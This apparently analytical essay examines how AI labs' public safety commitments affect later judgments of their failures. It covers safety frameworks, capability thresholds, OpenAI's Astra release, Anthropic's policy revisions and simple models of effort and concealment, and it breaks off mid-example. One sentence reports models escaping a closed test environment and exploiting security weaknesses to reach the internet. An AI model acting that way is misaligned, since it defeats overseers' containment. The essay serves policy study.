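# How public safety commitments change the way later AI lab failures are interpreted

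## What AI labs promise about safety, and what counts as a failure

The companies that build the most capable AI models publicly promise to test them for dangerous abilities and to add protections where the tests show a need. Many also promise to publish the results. No law required any of this at first, and most of it is still voluntary. But once a company has made a promise publicly, people use it to judge the company's later failures.

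On 25 March 2025, for example, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone, free of charge, and published nothing about safety testing, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group. Developers normally publish this information in a "model card" or "system card", a report on what a model can do and how it behaved in tests. Google's head of product for Gemini explained in early April that the company considered the release "experimental". A few days later, Fortune (2025) reported that by not publishing a card, Google had gone back on promises it made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. In an open letter that August, covered by TIME, a group of British lawmakers accused Google of a "failure to honour" its international commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

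A hypothetical second developer might release an equally strong model in the same week, also without a safety report, but never have signed a safety commitment. The example is hypothetical because real labs differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. The public would know as little about the second model as about the first, and the danger that tests might have revealed would be no smaller. Critics could call the second release careless but not a broken promise, and the lawmakers would have had to write a different letter.

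One question is whether people judge a company more harshly for the same lapse if it had promised to avoid it. Another is whether expecting that judgment changes what the company does. It might take more care to keep its word, but it might also promise less next time or say less when it falls short. Answering either question clearly requires knowing what the companies have promised and what would count as failing, and there is less agreement on both points than one might expect.

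### The kinds of promise

The most detailed kind of safety commitment is the safety framework, a document that a developer maintains on catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

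METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe protections for models in use, but only nine contain capability thresholds, so a company can have a "framework" without naming a level of ability at which its conduct would change. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

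A second kind is the one-off pledge, which several companies usually sign together at a government's invitation. Examples include the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, which sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Both texts are short and general. They commit companies to report publicly on what their models can do, but set no deadline. On a strict reading, Google was therefore later than usual with its Gemini report but had not broken any commitment.

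Statements of principle are the loosest kind of commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic said that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". It is hard to think of a single action by a company that would plainly violate this principle.

One company can have all of these at once. Anthropic lists its safety practices on a public page beside the pledges they are meant to fulfill. It also has two frameworks, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. OpenAI also has two, and the overlap has already caused problems.

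### A threshold rule at work

Under a threshold rule, if tests show that a model has a specified ability, the developer must have a specified protection in place before going further. OpenAI publicly applied such a rule to a model called Astra in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each area of risk it tracks, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-day flaws (ones the defenders do not yet know about) and build working exploits for them against many well-defended systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and run novel attacks on hard targets given only a high-level goal.

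OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that after several days of evaluations it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes some of the testing behind the eventual rating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because material from public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, OpenAI also built a private test from recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

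OpenAI told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. It paused some internal work. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the launch lists the added protections, including stricter isolation of the systems used to develop the model and encryption of its saved copies.

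The release came 27 days after the warning. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had announced a finding against its own commercial interest and had delayed a product. But the rule calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A low score shows that an outsider would struggle to tell from the document whether the company had kept its word. It does not show that the company behaves dangerously, since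 the scores rate only the documents and measure them against industries with decades of practice.

### Incident, breach, revision, abandonment

People call several different things a failure.

An incident is a harmful or unsafe event involving a model or a lab, whether or not anyone had promised to prevent it. For example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

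A breach is conduct that falls short of a commitment still in force, whether or not it harms anyone. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Missing the deadline was a breach even though no model had misbehaved.

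A revision changes a policy's text, making it stricter or looser. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic made its policy stricter by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Abandonment removes a commitment altogether, as when Anthropic in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

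Breaches and revisions of a safety commitment are easy to tell apart on paper, but outsiders constantly confuse them, mostly through no fault of their own. One reason is that a lab can avoid a breach by revising its promise first. Suppose a lab has promised not to release a model with a certain ability until it has a certain protection. If it releases the model without the protection, that is a breach. If it deletes the promise on Monday and releases the model on Friday, that is only a revision, though the public faces the same model with the same protection missing. Someone who looks at the result will see a broken promise in both cases, while someone who reads only the text in force on Friday will see compliance in the second.

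Poor record-keeping makes this worse. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes no log of changes and gives no reasons for them, observers cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. A promise can also leave an impression that its wording does not support. A footnote in Anthropic's old policy allowed the company to relax safeguards if competitors did not match them, yet many readers took the pause commitment as binding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

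Sometimes two documents support opposite verdicts on the same event. In May 2026 OpenAI published its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a new California law. It committed OpenAI to placing each new model in a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not done this for Astra or for two earlier releases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in any of the three system cards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The older framework, however, has no category for loss of control.

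The same release is therefore an example of a threshold rule that worked or of an alleged breach, depending on which document one reads. An outsider also cannot tell from a system card whether OpenAI skipped the ratings or made them and left them out of the card.

### Ordinary iteration

Some revisions are ordinary iteration. A competent developer should correct its thresholds, tests and safeguards as knowledge improves. Developers write frameworks for abilities that no model yet has, so some of their guesses will be wrong. A benchmark stops being informative once models have seen the answers in training, which is why OpenAI wrote a new test for Astra. Developers also need to update goals they have met. In April 2026, Anthropic removed the launch of some ambitious security research projects from its list of safety goals because it had launched them, and replaced it with more detailed goals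 for those projects.

OpenAI and Anthropic both indicated that they would keep revising their safety frameworks. When OpenAI published its second framework, it wrote that it expected its approach to keep evolving. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that goes back to the first version.

Ordinary iteration can legitimately loosen a safety policy as well as tighten it. For example, a threshold set too low takes effort to meet without improving safety. A change counts as ordinary iteration if the developer has learned something about the risk, the test or the safeguard, and can say what it learned. A change made because rivals are catching up may be defensible on other grounds, but it is not ordinary iteration, because rivals' progress does not make the lab's own model less dangerous.

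### Promising a result and promising a report

AI developers make outcome promises, to achieve or avoid something, and reporting promises, to tell others what happened. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic made an outcome promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Its current policy relies more on reporting promises, including one to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

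Bad news affects outcome promises and reporting promises differently. If Anthropic found that one of its models posed an unacceptable risk and continued anyway, it would break its outcome promise, but it could still fully keep its reporting promise by publishing the finding in a Risk Report. A lab can also miss an outcome because the problem turned out to be harder than anyone thought, whereas it can nearly always publish a document on time.

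The disputes over Gemini and over OpenAI's risk tiers are both about missing reports, which anyone can notice online. A missing safeguard is visible mainly to staff, so the known breaches are likely to be a skewed sample. They probably don't show that labs break promises about reporting more often than promises about safeguards.

### Who does the judging

Several groups judge an AI lab's conduct, and they have different concerns. Regulators in California and the European Union can now attach legal consequences to a safety framework, so its exact wording matters to them. Business customers who build on a model may inherit its risks and want to know how large those are. Staff see things that nobody else can, and Anthropic lets them report possible violations of its policy anonymously. Investors need warnings before they buy. When Anthropic filed to sell shares, it told them that its technology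 could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A securities lawyer would call that prudent disclosure, though a campaigner might well see a confession. The press condenses events into headlines, such as Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

Even people with the same expertise disagree about what a policy commits a lab to. Williams and Freund found some explicit commitments in Anthropic's 2026 policy, "albeit relatively modest ones", and came round to a fairly favourable view of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that nothing in the same policy was a commitment. If careful specialists can read the policy either way, they will also disagree about whether a later lapse under it is a breach.

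### From one framework to twelve

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading developers make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework; OpenAI publishes its own before the year ends |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve published frameworks; Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report |
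| September 2025 | California enacts its law on frontier AI, in force from January 2026 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy and drops the pause commitment |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its second framework |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI slows work on Astra, rates it Critical and releases it |

Developers adopted safety frameworks quickly, but then adoption stopped. METR counted twelve developers with a framework in March 2025 and still twelve in December. Since March, developers have been rewriting existing frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies had published or updated a framework during 2025, and that most risk management efforts remained voluntary. After the next incident, then, people will judge most developers against promises that the developers wrote themselves and can still change.

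## The view that public promises make labs more careful

The people who designed the first safety frameworks wanted AI labs to expose themselves to criticism. They believed that publicly committing to a safeguard would give a lab a stronger reason to build it, because failing would then hurt the lab more.

### The original case

The original argument for threshold rules appears in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). One of its examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. The developer would need safeguards that reliably stop users from getting that help, and enough security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could not deploy the model, even internally, without the safeguards, and it would have to avoid developing further models with that ability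 if it lacked the security.

METR expected a policy that lists required protections to change a developer's priorities. A manager can use the list to decide which of twenty projects to staff first, while a general belief in caution isn't specific enough for that. The rest of the company wants to keep building more capable models, and the policy allows this only if the protections work, so even an engineer with no interest in catastrophic risk has a reason to care whether they are ready.

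METR suggested an escape clause under which a developer might in some scenarios continue its work if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Most executives would want to avoid making that announcement, so even the escape clause gave a lab some reason to finish its safeguards on time.

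Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom METR credits with much of the idea, put more weight on urgency. He argued in 2023 that AI developers were not prepared for very powerful systems, and that a vague promise to improve safety later was not enough. He thought written conditions for a pause would make protections urgent, and a pause more likely if they came too late. He guessed that a very good, well-executed policy might cut the risk tenfold. He also thought labs should openly claim to be developing AI responsibly, so that critics could press them whenever they couldn't defend the claim.

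Christiano and METR hoped voluntary promises would make regulation easier, since governments could learn from practices that labs had already tried. Neither thought the promises could replace regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, thinks a promise can be useful even if the company is free to abandon it. He never counted on a lab pausing on its own, but he hoped that a safety policy would act as a forcing function, a public goal that gets work done because missing it would be embarrassing or costly. A company that has said what it thinks safe development requires will try hard not to fall short of its own standard in public.

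### Why a promise might bind

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. A negotiator who has publicly sworn never to accept less than a certain price may get it, but only because the other side knows that breaking the oath would hurt the negotiator, who therefore can't easily back down.

A commitment device is what economists call an arrangement people make to bind their future selves, such as a smoker giving a friend money to keep if he smokes again. A lab's safety promise is partly a commitment device. The managers who make it know that in a year they may be tempted to release a finished model without a safeguard because a competitor is about to launch.

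When a promise is public, onlookers can penalise whoever breaks it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis between two states in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty from onlookers at home that grows as the public confrontation goes on. The side facing the larger penalty is less likely to back down. Its opponent can also learn from its persistence, because bluffing is riskier for a leader with a demanding audience.

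METR similarly hoped that adopting a policy would be a reliable sign of how a developer would act when its models became dangerous. By Fearon's logic, this works only if adopting the policy would hurt a developer that doesn't intend to keep it. Political scientists still disagree about how often leaders incur audience costs outside models and survey experiments.

### How a promise could change effort

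A simple example shows how the penalty might affect a lab's choices. Suppose the lab can put low or high effort into a safeguard. Low effort costs nothing extra, and the safeguard fails 30% of the time. High effort costs an extra 15 units, and the safeguard fails 10% of the time. A failure costs the lab 60 units in repairs and lost business. The expected cost is 18 for low effort (30% of 60) and 21 for high effort (15 plus 10% of 60), so a lab that cares only about its own costs will choose low effort.

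Now suppose the lab has publicly promised that the safeguard will work. Breaking that promise would add 40 to the cost of a failure.

| | Expected cost of low effort | Expected cost of high effort |
|---|---|---|
| No promise (a failure costs 60) | 18 | 21 |
| Promise (a failure costs 100) | 30 | 25 |

High effort is now the cheaper option. It costs 15 and cuts the chance of failure by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile once a failure costs more than 75. The promise needed to add only a little over 15 to the cost of a failure. Mild embarrassment can be enough if the decision was already close, which is why Karnofsky's argument doesn't require an ironclad commitment. But if a failure would otherwise have cost the lab only 10, even a penalty of 40 would leave low effort cheaper.

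The example assumes that outsiders see every failure. If they discover only half, and the rest cost the lab nothing, the expected cost of a failure drops from 100 to 50. Low effort then costs 15 in total and high effort 20, so the lab goes back to low effort even though its promise is still public. With these numbers, the promise leads the lab to choose high effort only if outsiders discover more than three-quarters of failures.

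### Promises in the field

Field trials offer some evidence that an audience can change what people do. *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment* (Breza and Chandrasekhar, 2019) reports a trial with about 1,300 savers in 60 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. Each saver set a six-month savings goal, and surveyors visited every fortnight to check the balance and remind the saver of the goal. In half of the villages, the researchers randomly selected some savers to have a "monitor", another randomly chosen villager who received fortnightly updates on the saver's progress. Savers without monitors also had goals and reminders, so comparing the two groups comes close to isolating the effect of having another villager watch.

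Savers with monitors ended up with 36% more in total savings, including cash kept at home, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from about 5% to 76%. The share who reached their goal rose from 7% to 14%, so most people with a monitor still missed it. Well-connected monitors had a larger effect, as one would expect if savers cared what the rest of the village heard about them, and 63% of monitors did tell others about the saver's progress. Reputation may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers paid monitors up to 200 rupees if their savers did well, which gave monitors a reason to press them to save.

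Public pledges by professionals have a weaker record. Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues (2020), in *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice*, randomised 196 practices or small groups of practices. Some doctors displayed a poster in their consulting rooms that showed their name and photograph and committed them to prescribe antibiotics responsibly. Practices with only the poster dispensed an estimated 5.7 more antibiotic items per 1,000 patients than practices without it, against a baseline of 463. That difference could easily be chance, and the trial showed no sign of the intended drop.

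An earlier American trial of a similar poster found a drop of 19.7 percentage points in inappropriate prescribing. The review *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers’ implementation of evidence-based guidelines* gives a confidence interval of 5.8 to 33.4 points for that result. But the trial involved only 14 prescribers, compared with almost 900 in England.

Sallis and colleagues offer possible reasons for the difference. In the American trial, a coordinator went to the clinics to photograph the doctors and get their consent in person. In England, an assistant could have dealt with the poster while the doctor paid little attention. English doctors also had about ten minutes per patient, half the American norm, so some may have wanted to keep the pledge but lacked the time to explain why a patient didn't need antibiotics. The French study *French general practitioners’ and patients’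 acceptability of a public commitment charter* found that few doctors who displayed a similar charter felt publicly committed by it.

More importantly for AI labs, the Indian monitors received figures every fortnight, whereas a patient reading a doctor's poster doesn't know how often that doctor prescribes antibiotics. A safety framework is more like the poster if outsiders can't check its results, while a dated goal with a published result is more like the savings account. Even then, a lab writes its goals knowing that outsiders will read them, so it can choose easy ones. The savers chose their goals before they knew whether they would have a monitor.

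### How a lab differs from a person or a state

A saver who makes a promise is the one who has to keep it. At a lab, executives make the promise, but many engineers, salespeople and managers have to keep it. Most of them will feel little personal shame if the company falls short, so the promise has to influence their work through budgets, deadlines and performance reviews.

The comparison with a head of state is also imperfect because voters can remove a leader who backs down, while a chief executive answers mainly to directors and investors, who may be pleased when the company drops an expensive promise. The penalty is more likely to come from others, such as employees who quit or regulators who stop believing the company. A lab also has no opponent to test its promise, as a leader does in Fearon's crisis, so years may pass before anyone learns whether the lab meant what it said.

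None of this rules out Karnofsky's mechanism, but it suggests that much of any effect should appear inside the company, where outsiders can rarely see it.

### What happened inside Anthropic

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy about a year after the company adopted it, and has worked there full-time since January 2025. When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, he described what the old version had achieved.

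Karnofsky's best example is protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic's old policy required a set of stronger protections, called ASL-3, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company switched these on in May 2025. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous content. Karnofsky says Anthropic's researchers prioritized developing the classifiers largely because of the policy.

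Once the classifiers existed, engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide whom to exempt. Partner companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks. All these people had different managers and different opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, kept track of decisions that might affect it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks would have been weaker without this policy or one very like it, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

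The effect on security was mixed. The policy also set an ASL-3 standard for security, which led Anthropic to build up its security work faster. Karnofsky thinks this was good, but much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave the company's systems. Because a model's weights are very large files, these limits make them slow to steal. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that it displaced many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

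Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such employees. On that reading, Anthropic could probably have met the standard without the limits on outgoing data. The promise evidently changed where Anthropic put its effort, but it is less clear that the change was right.

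Karnofsky's third example is the report Anthropic wrote for its board and the public when it activated the ASL-3 protections, explaining why it believed it met the standard. Writing the report helped staff find the weakest points in their case. Later, when someone proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. No rule prohibited these changes, but because Anthropic had published an explanation, staff had to be willing to defend them in writing and could be embarrassed if their reasons were weak.

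All this is one insider's testimony. Karnofsky helped design the original policy, led the work on its replacement and is married to Anthropic's president, so he has reasons to think well of the project and had reasons to stress the old version's faults while defending the new one. To his credit, he reports disappointing results. But Anthropic might have built strong safeguards against biological weapons without the policy, perhaps out of fear of lawsuits or because many of its staff care about the risk. A similar lab with no safety framework would make a useful comparison, but the leading labs all have one.

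It is also unclear how much the publicity mattered. By Karnofsky's own account, most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that the goal was public and that the leadership supported it. Anyone who put the goal at risk would meet resistance from colleagues. An internal goal with equally firm leadership support might have had much the same effect.

### Ambitious, achievable and beneficial

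Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works well only if the goal is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning it will still look worthwhile if circumstances change. His main example of an unachievable goal is ASL-4, the next level of protection, which staff generally took to mean protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

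The sense of urgency around ASL-3 did not carry over. Staff could try long shots that would probably fail, or they could make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. (Karnofsky also felt pressure to conclude that the models were not dangerous enough to trigger the requirement, which is evidence for the opposite view of promises.)

In the effort example, suppose low effort is certain to miss the goal and high effort misses it 95% of the time. With the promise in place, low effort costs 100 and high effort costs 110, so the lab has no reason to choose high effort. A very easy goal has the same problem. If low effort fails 5% of the time and high effort 1%, the costs are 5 and 16, and the lab again chooses low effort. The promise changes behaviour only when extra effort greatly raises the chance of success. The example does not cover Karnofsky's third condition.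 A company that fears embarrassment may work just as hard on a useless goal as on a useful one.

Anthropic tried to apply these lessons in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), which lists safety goals with target dates. The company says it hopes that publishing the goals will act as a forcing function. Williams and Freund describe the goals as non-binding, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it misses them. The Roadmap is therefore a reasonable test of Karnofsky's version of the argument, in which embarrassment is the main pressure on labs. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the original wording and deadline of each goal that the company has since completed, changed or dropped.

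| Goal set in February 2026 | Deadline | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on customer data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
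| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal fits Karnofsky's conditions best. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it could build an internal method to match the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. It tested an automated system on eight questions from the programme against three generations of classifiers, giving 24 combinations. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system took a day or two, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.

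Anthropic finished almost three months early, but it also designed the test and judged the result. AI models improved quickly during 2026, so the goal may have become easier to reach.

Other goals were less ambitious. Anthropic had said it was highly confident that it would finish the data retention report and begin the security projects on time. After finishing the report, it decided not to set a new public goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would keep the work moving well enough without one.

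One of the security projects was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security. Anthropic moved the deadline for the trial's first phase from May to September so it could put more people on general security improvements. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy neglected this kind of work, so the change may well have been good for safety. But outsiders can't easily tell a change of priorities from a project that is running late.

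Anthropic retired the Constitution goal 18 days after its deadline. The goal called for reviewing samples of training data for conflicts with the Constitution. Anthropic stopped routine reviews because they found nothing that its existing checks had missed. If so, continuing them would have served only appearances. The goal also called for thorough attempts to find flaws in the company's own arguments that its models are safe, and Anthropic acknowledged doing less of this than it had intended. When it launched the Roadmap, the company said it would try to avoid weakening goals simply because it couldn't carry them out. It gave no reason for the shortfall, so outsiders can't tell whether it weakened this goal for that reason.

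## The view that public promises make failures harder to admit

Anthropic faced few consequences for admitting that it had fallen short of its Constitution goal, because the goal was non-binding. Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February, some admissions would have required the company to stop training and releasing models. A company that has made such a promise may find it much harder to admit that it has reached the point where it must stop.

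### How a promise could discourage candour

Like the case for promises, this argument starts from the penalty for breaking one. A lab that promised an outcome and missed it has to admit both the failure and the broken promise, so it faces a larger penalty for candour than if it had promised nothing.

This matters more because the lab often judges for itself whether it has failed. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" of whether the company had shown that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. They also decided whether to deploy the model.

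A lab has a reason to avoid making a bad finding if the finding would seriously harm it and the lab itself decides whether to make it. It can read unclear evidence leniently, run fewer tests, word its promises so vaguely that nothing clearly breaks them, or say nothing. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, because honest people could decide either way when the evidence is unclear, and the consequences of one answer may push them toward the other.

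### The pressure inside Anthropic

The best evidence for this view comes from Karnofsky, whose account also supplied the best evidence that promises make a lab more careful. He worried about two high thresholds in Anthropic's old policy, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed either threshold, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring little public benefit.

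He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked these abilities and that the company's protections were on track to be strong enough, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

His testimony about the pressure deserves more weight than his belief that the company's past assessments were reasonable. Reporting the pressure helped his case for dropping the pause commitment, but it also invited suspicion of those assessments. Someone influenced by the pressure would probably also believe the assessments were reasonable.

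Anthropic behaved differently when the burden of caution was reasonable. In May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says it took the precautionary course in such cases. At the higher thresholds, the same caution in response to equally unclear evidence might have meant halting development. In November 2026 Anthropic did declare that a threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met, but by then its policy no longer required a pause.

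Williams and Freund found a similar problem in the footnote that served as the old policy's escape clause. They thought relying on it would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its model added little to the risk already coming from rivals, even if it added a lot. They thought it was better that Anthropic dropped the commitment openly and explained why.

Karnofsky thinks it is bad to make people afraid of making mistakes, admitting them, and changing things that aren't working, and he believes this has happened to some extent with safety frameworks. He would like critics to ask whether a revision is an improvement, without presuming that any loosening is wrong. That is reasonable advice for critics who can judge the revision on its merits. Many can't, because the relevant evidence is inside the company, so a broken promise is one of the few warning signs they have.

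### When hiding becomes cheaper

A promise also makes it worse for a lab to be caught hiding a failure, so promises may not favour concealment. Suppose admitting a failure would do a lab 20 units of harm, while hiding it would do 100 units if somebody found out and none otherwise. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected harm from hiding the failure is 30 units, so the lab admits it.

Now suppose the lab had made an outcome promise that this failure would not happen. Breaking that promise raises the penalty for admitting the failure by 40, to 60. It raises the penalty for being caught hiding the failure by 60, to 160, because the lab has now broken its word and covered it up. With a 30% chance of being caught, hiding the failure has an expected penalty of 48, which is less than 60, so the lab keeps quiet.

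A promise only to disclose such failures has a different effect, because admitting one keeps the promise. The lab might lose 5 more than before by admitting a failure, because more people read a report they have been told to expect. Hiding the failure would break the promise, which again adds 60 to the loss if anyone finds out. The lab now loses 25 by admitting the failure and an expected 48 by hiding it, so it is candid again.

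| | Cost of admitting | Cost of hiding if discovered | Expected cost of hiding at 30% | Admission is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 20 | 100 | 30 | 20% |
| Outcome promise | 60 | 160 | 48 | 37.5% |
| Reporting promise | 25 | 160 | 48 | about 16% |
| Both promises | 65 | 220 | 66 | about 30% |

The bottom row adds the effects of the two promises. A lab that has made both is barely better off admitting the failure, at 65 against 66 for not admitting it.

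Let *A* be the penalty for admitting a failure, *H* the penalty for discovered concealment and *p* the chance of discovery. Admission has the lower expected penalty when *A* < *pH*, or equivalently when *p* > *A*/*H*. A promise that adds *a* to the penalty for admission and *h* to the penalty for discovered concealment changes this threshold to (*A* + *a*)/(*H* + *h*). The threshold rises when *a*/*A* > *h*/*H*, that is, when the promise raises the penalty for admission by a larger proportion than the penalty for discovered concealment. The outcome promise triples the penalty for admission and raises the penalty for discovered concealment by only 60%, so it raises the threshold. The reporting promise raises the penalty for admission by 25%.

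The promise changes the lab's decision only if the real chance of discovery lies between the old and new cut-offs, which are 20% and 37.5% for the outcome promise. At a 10% chance, the lab hides its failures with or without the promise, and at 50% it admits them either way.

### What hiding does to care

A lab that can hide a failure also has less reason to prevent it. It will choose whichever of admission and concealment harms it less, so its loss from a failure is the smaller of *A* and *pH*. With the outcome promise, that loss is 48, while an honest lab would lose 60.

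Suppose extra testing costs 10 units and cuts the chance of failure by 20 percentage points. The testing is worthwhile only if a failure costs the lab more than 50 units. After a public promise, a lab that always admitted its failures would do the testing, but a lab that could hide them would not. Without the promise, a failure would cost 20 units, so the lab would also skip the testing. The promise therefore makes the lab less open about its failures without making it more careful.

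The outcome promise would still encourage cheaper precautions. Testing that costs 6 and works equally well is worthwhile if a failure costs more than 30, so the lab would do it with the promise but not without it. The reporting promise keeps the lab candid, but a failure then costs only 25, so the lab has little new reason to avoid one. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic's new policy loses this kind of incentive. The earlier pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. They doubt that people would react as strongly to a Risk Report in which the company called the risk unacceptable and justified the release anyway.

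A regulator can largely avoid this trade-off. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies enforcement in which people can report their own harmful acts. Those who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, and the authority saves the expense of detecting them. In the example, a regulator could set the lab's total loss from admitting a failure at 47, just below its expected loss from hiding it. The lab would then admit its failures and have almost as much reason to prevent them as a lab that planned to hide them. But critics, customers and journalists decide separately how harshly to treat an admission, and none of them can guarantee the total in advance. Hospitals and airlines have tried to reduce the harm from admitting errors by protecting staff who report them.

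### An honest mechanic with a reputation to protect

The example assumes a penalty for admitting failure. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed how such a penalty could arise from reasonable suspicion, and how trying to avoid it could make an honest expert useless.

The expert is a car mechanic who serves many motorists, one at a time. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. The wrong repair hurts a motorist more than the right one helps, so nobody would hire a mechanic who chose at random. The mechanic is either honest and wants what the motorist wants, or dishonest and replaces every engine. Later motorists can see which repairs the mechanic made, but not whether the cars needed them.

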